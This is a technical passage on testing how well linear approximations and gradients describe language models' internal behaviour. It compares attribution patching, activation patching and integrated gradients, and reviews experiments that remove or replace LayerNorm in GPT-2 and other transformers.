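relative error = ‖f(h + δ) − f(h) − Jδ‖ / ‖f(h + δ) − f(h)‖

The analyst plots the relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true change in the output, against ‖δ‖/‖h‖ on logarithmic axes. For a smooth function, the absolute error initially grows as the square of the step and the true change grows in proportion to the step, so the curve starts as a straight line with a slope of 1. The usable range ends where the curve crosses a chosen tolerance, such as 20 per cent.

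A single RMSNorm layer provides a benchmark. For a change perpendicular to the hidden state, the relative error of the linear approximation is 0.5 per cent at a step of 1 per cent, 5 per cent at a step of 10 per cent, and 54 per cent at a step of 100 per cent. If the measured curve is far above these values, a single normalisation layer can't explain the error.

The plot should also show the size of the changes that the analysis makes. Murphy and Brostow gave their steering vectors the median length of the hidden states, which is a step of about 100 per cent, so the Jacobian's accuracy at 1 per cent is not relevant to them.

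Recording the size and direction of the predicted change separately is useful because a prediction with the right direction but half the right size needs only a scaling factor, while one with the wrong direction can't be used for steering.

### Random directions, features and real differences

The third step is to draw the curve for three kinds of direction: random directions, feature directions such as lens vectors, and differences between real activations at the same position in two prompts. In the last case, the path ends at an activation the model actually produces.

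Random directions are the easiest to test but the least informative. Fernando and Guitchounts found that early blocks of Llama 3.1 8B stretch the most amplified direction about a million times as much as the least amplified one. In the middle blocks, the ratio is between 100 and 1,000. The Jacobian through all 32 blocks had an effective rank of about seven, and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 4 per cent of its length in any given seven-dimensional subspace. A good result for random directions may therefore mostly describe directions that have little effect on the model's output.

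Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved GPT-2's activations away from their true values. The output hardly changed at first and then changed quickly. Moving towards another real activation affected the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, describe this pattern as stable regions with sensitive boundaries. Similar prompts tend to share a region and lead to similar next tokens. The regions appear much larger than the polytopes of earlier research, the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. They also become more sharply defined with more training and in larger models, so analysts can't expect this problem for linear approximation to disappear in bigger networks.

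Inside a stable region, the Jacobian is small and accurately describes the model's local behaviour. The approximation error can therefore stay low up to the boundary, and an analyst who stops there will conclude that the direction doesn't matter. The weekday experiments described earlier showed the same pattern.

### Relation maps that needed a steeper slope

If real activations are on plateaus, a Jacobian computed there should understate the effect of moving from one to another. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, measured such a shortfall. They studied how a model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to an object, such as "trumpet", and approximated the computation by

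LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and the result is an estimate of the final hidden state. W is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the same relation, b is the constant term averaged over the same examples, and β is a scaling factor. The plain first-order approximation has β = 1.

Averaged over 47 relations in GPT-J, the map's top token matched the model's for 43 per cent of subjects with β = 1 and about 59 per cent with β = 2.25, the value the researchers chose for that model. They also compared the average Jacobian's prediction with the true change between two subjects.

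| Relation | True change divided by predicted change |
|---|---|
| Person and sport | 2.5 |
| Object and category | 3.1 |
| Country and capital | 4.2 |
| Name and birthplace | 4.3 |

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to layer normalisation. The model normalises the subject's state before it contributes to the output, then normalises the output before making the prediction, so changes in scale do not reach the prediction. The Jacobian can therefore have the right direction but be the wrong size.

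Normalisation alone probably doesn't account for factors this large. For one RMSNorm layer and two states of equal length separated by an angle θ, the exact Jacobian at the first state underestimates the move to the second, measured along the true change, by a factor of 1/cos²(θ/2). This factor is 1.33 at 60 degrees and reaches 2.5 only when the states are more than 100 degrees apart. Several layers could compound the effect. But plateaus offer another explanation, because the researchers computed W at real subjects, while the straight path between two subjects crosses the region where the output changes fast. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation scales held fixed would help distinguish the two explanations.

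Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, describe the role of β differently. They write the prediction as

average of f(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the example subjects. Only the second term depends on the new subject s. Without scaling, the first term dominates and the map returns much the same answer for everyone. This explains why a larger β helps, but not why the second term was too small to begin with.

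### Holding the length constant

The fourth step separates normalisation from the other sources of error. After adding δ, the analyst rescales the result to the original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + δ) / ‖h + δ‖

Rescaling the perturbed vector to its original length keeps the scale in the first RMSNorm layer the same. For LayerNorm, the length to preserve is that of the centred vector. For example, adding (0, 4) to (3, 4) gives (3, 8), and rescaling this to length 5 gives (1.76, 4.68). The RMSNorm output is (0.497, 1.324) both before and after rescaling, but the linear approximation's predictions differ.

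| Change to (3, 4) | Error of the exact Jacobian | Error of the frozen Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| To (3, 8), length free | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| To (1.76, 4.68), length held at 5 | 0.06 | 0 |

In a full model, the scales of later normalisation layers can still change. The analyst can prevent this by storing every scale from the original run and reusing it in the changed run. If the error of the linear approximation mostly disappears, normalisation caused most of it; otherwise, attention or the MLPs are responsible.

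For changes between similar prompts, the difference is often modest. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the normalisation scale varies little from one forward pass to the next, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. The difference can be larger when a component is removed, because removal usually reduces the norm of the hidden state.

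When removing a component shortens the state, the normalisation layer partly undoes the removal. In the earlier example of direct logit attribution, the smaller scale restored 25 per cent of the removed component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in trained models when they removed single attention heads. Changes in the final LayerNorm's scale offset as much as 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Some later neurons also compensated, and the amount of self-repair varied a good deal between prompts.

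The table lists what the first four steps can show.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Finite-difference error grows as the step shrinks | Rounding |
| Error stays constant at small steps, even in double precision | Wrong or partly frozen derivative |
| Error appears only along the hidden state | Frozen normalisation scale |
| Small prediction, then a large change beyond a certain step | Edge of a plateau, or a saturated softmax |
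| True change levels off below the prediction | Softmax or soft-capping approaching its limit, or self-repair |
| Output jumps at one exact step size | Switch between experts |
| Error disappears with the length or scales held fixed | Normalisation |
| Error is small for random directions and large for real differences | Random directions miss what the model responds to |

### Comparing the ranking with activation patching

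Many analysts need only a list of the components that matter most, and a linear estimate can rank components correctly even if it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. The last step is therefore to compute attribution patching scores, patch a sample of the same components directly, and compare the two rankings.

Nanda (2023) ran this comparison on GPT-2 Small, using the name task described earlier, when he introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*. The estimates were close to the true effects for attention heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for the outputs of most layers, but poor for the first MLP and for the residual stream as a whole.

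Nanda attributes the approximation's poor results on whole-stream patches to LayerNorm, which makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. One head's output is a small part of the stream and mostly perpendicular to it, whereas patching the whole stream replaces everything at once, and the derivative leaves out any part of the change that points along the hidden state. Nanda had expected the approximation to be nearly perfect close to the output, where the model is almost linear apart from normalisation, and was surprised that it was not. He suggested treating the LayerNorm scale as a constant, which RelP later tested. He attributes the poor results for the first MLP to a different cause, which is that in GPT-2 Small this layer acts largely as an extension of the token embeddings, and there is no reason to expect the points between two words'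 embeddings to be meaningful.

The method is attractive because it is fast. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so Nanda estimates that it is 30,000 times faster. Later comparisons support using it for a first search. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used it to score the connections between components, and found the relevant part of a network better than all existing automated methods did. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching beat the other fast approximations they tested, even without their fixes for saturation and cancellation.

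Low-ranked components need checking too, and Kramár and colleagues give a way to bound the probability that important ones were missed. A simple version patches a random sample of low-ranked components. If none of 300 has an effect above the chosen threshold, the analyst can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all low-ranked components do. Because of saturation, it is best to run the comparison in both directions between the two prompts.

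### Patching as an imperfect standard

The gradient can be right even when it disagrees with activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that the literature contains many versions of patching and little agreement on how to choose between them. They examined how the output measure and the method of corrupting the prompt affect patching results.

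Some patches produce states that the model would never reach. Even a real activation may be unnatural in the context of another prompt, and setting an activation to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the component's usual role. The resulting score can be misleading. In Nanda's example, the name task, the logit difference is −x on one prompt and x on the other. Replacing all the logits with zeros gives a difference of 0, which counts as restoring half of the correct behaviour even though it destroys all the information.

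Redundancy is another difficulty. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one has no effect, so patching makes both look unimportant. In GPT-2 Small, some heads take over when another fails. Attribution patching still identifies the original head as important in such cases, which Nanda considers partly an advantage because the head does matter in the unmodified run.

The layer at which a state is patched also affects the result. Hernandez and colleagues replaced one subject's hidden state with another's and found that the effect weakened in later layers. They suggest that attention has by then copied information about the original subject to other positions. A patch in a late layer can thus fail even if the state was important earlier.

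It is sensible to patch with more than one kind of replacement, such as the activation from a second prompt and an average activation. If the ranking changes with the replacement, a mismatch with the gradient is weak evidence against the linear approximation.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients are the standard remedy when one derivative is not enough. For a move from x₀ to x₁, the exact change in the output is

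f(x₁) − f(x₀) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) · (x₁ − x₀) dt

The formula follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and Hernandez and colleagues used the same identity to define their measure of the true change. In practice, the analyst computes the gradient at several points on the line, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by x₁ − x₀. Each coordinate's share of the product is its attribution.

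Ten points take ten backward passes instead of one. Ten may also be too few if the path crosses a plateau, because the output may change only in a short stretch of the path that all ten points miss. The attributions should add up to the true change in output, so a large gap between the two means that the analysis needs more points. This check doesn't show whether the individual attributions are sensible.

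The shares depend on the baseline x₀. For example, a gated MLP might multiply two factors, a and b, with a = 10 and b = 3 at x₁.

| Baseline for (a, b) | Share of a | Share of b | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| (0, 3) | 30 | 0 | 30 |

All three rows are exact, but each applies to a different question. In circuit discovery, the natural baseline is the matching activation from a second prompt, because patching makes the same comparison. A baseline of zero may be far from anything the model produces. With either baseline, most points on the line mix two states and may lie in the gaps between stable regions.

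*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied the idea to finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Its method moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other, computes gradients at each step, and uses the average to score every connection. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits from plain attribution patching. Both kinds overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention, so overlap would not have revealed the difference. Moving the inputs takes little compute, because one backward pass per step covers all connections. But patching a single connection would follow a different path, so a connection's score no longer exactly equals the effect of patching it.

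Integrated gradients also fail if the output jumps, as it can when a model switches between experts.

### Linear enough for steering

Recent measurements of how linear language models are differ, partly because they test different things. The results most favourable to linearity come from relation maps. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that a map for capital cities agreed with the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for relations between word forms, multiplying by the average Jacobian works nearly as well as the full map, which also adds a constant. It tested GPT-J and Llama-7b but didn't check whether the maps also work for interventions.

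The same method can fail badly on a relation that looks similar. For the names of people's fathers, the agreement in OLMo-3-7B was 7.5 per cent. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't get above 6 per cent for company chief executives in GPT-J with any linear method, although they tested only companies for which the model answered correctly. Rohweder and colleagues argue that much of the variation comes from the subject's hidden state. They built a lens from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which contains no information about the relation. Across 28 relations, the relation maps tended to be more accurate when this lens ranked the model's answers higher, with a correlation of 0.74.

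High agreement can also have a trivial cause. For people's universities, the model's next token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a map could score well without distinguishing one person from another. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β on the same subjects they used for scoring, so their figures are somewhat optimistic.

Interventions succeed more often than predictions. Hernandez and colleagues inverted their maps to find the change in a subject's state that should make the model output a different object, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The edits worked in about 81 per cent of cases on average, compared with 59 per cent for the predictions, and scored higher for almost every relation.

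These edits are weaker support for the linear approximation than they seem, because editing is an easier test. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes the top prediction, so it only has to move the state into the right region. The researchers also made the edits 2.25 times as long as their scaled map implied, because longer edits worked better. A linear map that predicted sizes correctly would not have needed this. The plateau findings suggest that the extra length does no harm because the output changes little once a state is well inside a region.

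Steering can therefore work far outside the range where the Jacobian predicts the size of the effect, but with less control over side effects. In *JLence*, swapping the lens vectors for "France" and "China" in Gemma-2-9b changed the model's answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency to those for China. The same swap made the model name Beijing as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 0.72. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer about Germany stayed correct. These are one developer's results on a few prompts, but checking a related concept takes very little extra work, and without that check a steering experiment can't show whether it changed one concept or everything near it.

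## Removing normalisation from the model

Nanda blamed LayerNorm for most of attribution patching's error in the residual stream. If he was right, gradients should be more accurate in a model without normalisation layers. Researchers have made such models either by removing the layers from a trained network or by training a new network with something else in their place.

### Replacing the scale with a constant

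The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation σ. The removal procedure replaces σ with a fixed average σ̄ and keeps everything else:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

The Jacobian of this layer is the same for every input, so its exact and frozen versions coincide.

When Heimersheim made every normalisation scale in GPT-2 Small constant at once, the loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, even after fine-tuning. He instead replaced the normalisation layers one at a time and fine-tuned for some steps after each replacement. The loss jumped, sometimes to about 20, and then came back down.

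Tokens whose scale is far from the average cause much of the instability. The first token in a GPT-2 prompt can have a hidden state with almost ten times the norm of the others. Dividing it by a constant that suits ordinary tokens leaves it almost ten times too large when it enters the next component. Heimersheim gave first tokens and end-of-text tokens their own constant and removed these exceptions near the end of the process.

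He also treated the input to the queries and keys separately from the input to the values, because the values were more sensitive. A likely reason is that oversized queries and keys only change attention weights, which still sum to one, whereas an oversized value goes directly into the residual stream.

The whole process used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. The table compares his best model with a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm.

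| GPT-2 Small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on The Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
| Without LayerNorm | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |

On OpenWebText, the model without LayerNorm performs better than the original, but only because it had extra training on that dataset. Its loss is higher than the control's by 0.034 on OpenWebText and 0.050 on The Pile. Heimersheim estimates that an increase of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

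### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The average scale drifts during fine-tuning, so they kept recomputing it until they fixed the scale at each layer. They also added a training penalty on differences in scale between token positions. An earlier version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. Even with the penalty, some runs failed, most often because gradients exploded while they were removing the normalisation in front of the values.

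| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss gap to control, OpenWebText | Loss gap to control, filtered Pile | Loss gap to original, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 157 million | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 259 million | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Large | 310 million | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 413 million | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

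From Small to XL, the parameters grow twelvefold but the data only 2.6-fold, which is encouraging for larger models. But the data amounts come from schedules that the researchers tuned by hand, and four models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

The filtered version of The Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. On the unfiltered version, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original model. Three sequences caused nearly all of that loss, with losses in the millions on single tokens. Without a final normalisation layer to limit the length of the vector that the unembedding receives, and therefore the size of every logit, an unfamiliar sequence can produce logits of any size.

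In the preprint, Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the workshop version, they claim only that LayerNorm is not essential at inference. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Direct logit attribution, which divides a logit while holding the final normalisation scale fixed, should benefit most from removing normalisation. Baroni and colleagues tested every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, comparing the head's attributed share of the correct token's logit with its true direct effect. They measured the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final hidden state and recomputing the normalisation.

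| GPT-2 Small | Average error, as a share of the average true effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30 to 66% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39 to 75% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0 to 0% |

The zero follows from algebra, since a logit is a linear function of the final hidden state once the scale is constant. The 49 per cent is more informative because it measures the error from holding the scale fixed when estimating the effect of a deletion in an ordinary model.

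The figure may overstate the problem for analysts who compare two tokens. If deleting a head multiplies 1/σ by k, the error in a logit is (k − 1) times the frozen logit of the remaining components. Any part of that logit shared by all tokens cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The test used single logits, so this shared part counted as error.

### Attribution patching does not improve

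Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on the name task with GPT-2 Small. They patched the residual stream before each block, where the method is known to do badly. The 480 prompts varied the names, places and objects but kept every name at the same token position, and each prompt had counterparts with the names in every possible order. They ran attribution patching and activation patching on the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm.

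For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions in the control and subtracted the same total for the model without LayerNorm. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had improved the estimates. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were no better and perhaps slightly worse.

In GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the only nonlinear operations before the logits are attention and the activation function in the MLPs. All the remaining error in attribution patching on that model must therefore come from these two. Baroni and colleagues infer that they are also what limits attribution patching in ordinary models. This inference goes beyond the result, because the model without LayerNorm is a different network.

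In the control, fine-tuning alone left the accuracy of attribution patching about the same, so fine-tuning didn't hide an improvement from removing LayerNorm. But the network may also have adapted to the removal, and there is evidence that it did. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the first token's hidden state grows to a length of about 3,600. Without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500, similar to other tokens. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 per cent. The penalty on scale differences encourages equal lengths, but the researchers saw the same change in runs without it. If attention or the MLPs became more nonlinear to compensate for the missing normalisation, the new error could cancel the gain from removing it.

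Reusing the normalisation scales stored from the original run, as in the earlier test, would avoid this problem because it changes no weights. The analyst would also have to hold the scales fixed when computing the gradient.

The name task is also a weak test of normalisation, because its prompts are so similar that the scale probably changes little between them. Less similar prompts could give a different result.

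RelP provides some independent support for the inference. It holds fixed both the normalisation scale and the nonlinear factor in the activation function. In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, it correlated much better with activation patching than the plain gradient did. Since removing normalisation alone gave no improvement, the gain more likely came from fixing the nonlinear factor. But the comparison is loose, because the RelP test measured correlation and the normalisation test measured absolute error.

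There is fairly good evidence that normalisation is not the main source of error for GPT-2 Small on this task. There is no comparable test of a current model. GPT-2 lacks the gated MLPs that many current models use, and the researchers did not report this test for the larger models they had already converted. Edin and colleagues found that freezing the scale helped in five newer models, but they were scoring input tokens, which is closer to dividing an output among its inputs than to predicting the effect of a patch.

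### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, act almost entirely through the normalisation scale. Each adds a long vector in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. This hardly changes any logit directly, but it lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalisation layer shrinks all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. When a confidence neuron doubles the normalisation scale, the logits become 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 0.73 while the ranking stays the same.

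Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale gives these neurons a contribution close to zero, even though they can change every probability. An exact Jacobian includes their effect on the scale.

Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, replacing all three neurons' activations with their averages over the dataset lowered the entropy of the predictions (their average uncertainty) by over 3 per cent, but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the model without LayerNorm, the same replacement changed neither. The neurons had kept their large weights but lost the mechanism through which they worked. Their effect was also weaker in the control, so fine-tuning itself accounted for some of the weakening.

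The model without LayerNorm is also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The missing confidence neurons explain only part of the difference between the models with and without LayerNorm. When the researchers disabled the top three confidence neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

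*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* identifies another pressure towards overconfidence. Without a final normalisation layer, once the correct token ranks first, lengthening the final hidden state always lowers the training loss. Doubling the logits in the example to 8 and 4 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98 without adding any information about the text. The paper counters this with a penalty that keeps the length near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty compares positions with one another and sets no fixed target, so it may not stop the length from growing.

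The same paper removes normalisation during pre-training by gradually blending each normalisation layer into a constant rescaling. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, removing all but the final normalisation layer raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. An analyst of such a model has only one normalisation scale to deal with.

### Training with a squashing function

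Other researchers replace the layer from the start of training. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The number α is learned, and each coordinate passes through the curve separately. The derivative is

∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = αγᵢ(1 − tanh²(αxᵢ)), and ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = 0 for any other coordinate j

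so the Jacobian is a diagonal matrix. The table compares DyT with RMSNorm on the earlier example, with α at 0.5, the gain at one and no bias.

| | RMSNorm | DyT |
|---|---|---|
| Output for (3, 4) | (0.849, 1.131) | (0.905, 0.964) |
| Output for (3, 0) | (1.414, 0) | (0.905, 0) |
| Output for (6, 8) | (0.849, 1.131) | (0.995, 0.999) |
| Gradient times input at (3, 4), total for each output | (0, 0) | (0.271, 0.141) |

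Deleting the second coordinate now leaves the first output unchanged, so the coordinates are no longer coupled. The radial derivative is also no longer zero. But gradient times input still recovers only 30 per cent of the first output and 15 per cent of the second, because both coordinates are on the flat part of the curve.

Large coordinates make this worse. A massive activation of 500 produces an output of 1 and a derivative that a computer rounds to zero. Lowering the activation to 100 has no effect, as the derivative predicts, but lowering it to 1 reduces the output to 0.46. However, a massive activation doesn't shrink the other coordinates as it would under RMSNorm.

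*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates. The diagonal entries of the RMSNorm Jacobian equal (1/r)(1 − yᵢ²/d). If we hold r constant and solve for a function with this derivative, we get y = √d · tanh(x/(r√d)), which has the form of DyT.

*SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability benchmark that measures how features in neighbouring layers interact, replaces LayerNorm with DyT, whose simpler derivative makes the Jacobian of an MLP block practical to compute.

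*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces Derf, which uses erf(αx + s), where s is a learned shift and erf is a rescaled version of the normal cumulative distribution. Its derivative, (2α/√π)exp(−(αx + s)²), is also computed separately for each coordinate, but falls towards zero faster than that of tanh. The paper reports better results with Derf than with LayerNorm, RMSNorm or DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences.

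A method can use tanh and still keep the coupling. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) divides its input by the root mean square and then applies tanh to a tenth of the result. Its Jacobian is that of RMSNorm with each row multiplied by a number no larger than 0.1, so the derivative in the radial direction is still zero.

Saturation is common in trained models. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models with DyT and counted the inputs for which αx was above 2 or below −2, where the slope of tanh is at most 7 per cent of its maximum. The share was 49 per cent after training on 1 million tokens and 23 per cent after training on 118 million. With the larger dataset, DyT raised the loss by 10 to 28 per cent, depending on model size. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to train, and Verma traced the failures to the gated MLP, whose products may push activations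 onto the flat part of the curve.

These results come from one researcher's short runs, which used far less text per parameter than usual. Verma notes that they don't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who reported that DyT matched normalisation in large models, including LLaMA.

### How gradients grow without normalisation

In an untrained pre-norm model, the squared size of the Jacobian grows as a power of depth. Alekseev shows that it grows much faster when DyT or Derf replaces layer normalisation. In both cases, the variance of the hidden states rises in proportion to depth. But with DyT or Derf, only coordinates near zero still respond to a change, so the average squared derivative falls more slowly, as one over the square root of the variance rather than one over the variance.

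Block number b therefore multiplies the squared size by roughly 1 + 1/√b instead of 1 + 1/b. Over 100 blocks, the squared size grows by a factor of about 15 million instead of 101. This growth is called stretched-exponential because it is faster than any power of depth but slower than doubling at every block.

A smaller α slows the growth, but the deeper the model, the smaller α must be to match pre-norm. In Alekseev's tests on image classifiers, Derf models trained more slowly as blocks were added and failed beyond a certain depth, while pre-norm models trained about equally well at every depth. Starting with a smaller α postponed the failure, but a value of 0.1 made training slow. A blog post on the same work, *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical*, reports that a DyT model diverged without learning-rate warmup but trained normally with it.

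The theory describes networks before training, and the experiments cover early training of image models, usually with one run per setting. The results explain why DyT and Derf need careful tuning, but they don't establish how large the Jacobians of a trained language model will be.

### Which models are available

No current large language model appears to be available without normalisation. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes RMSNorm's design as largely unchanged across modern language models. Verma's largest DyT model has 3.78 billion parameters but was trained on at most 118 million tokens. The largest normalisation-free model that researchers have released for interpretability work is the converted GPT-2 XL.

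Removing the internal normalisation layers made text generation up to 1.18 times faster in the benchmark from *Gated Normalization Removal*, which gives developers a reason to try it. But Heimersheim doesn't expect developers of production models to accept a 0.05 increase in loss for the sake of interpretability. Some replacements for normalisation also wouldn't help an analyst. *LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) replaces LayerNorm with a tiny neural network that computes a scale and a shift from the whole hidden state, which suits some hardware but keeps the coupling between coordinates.

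The converted GPT-2 models are still useful for testing methods. An analyst can run a new gradient method on a converted model and on its fine-tuned control. If the method fails equally on both, a better treatment of normalisation is unlikely to fix it.
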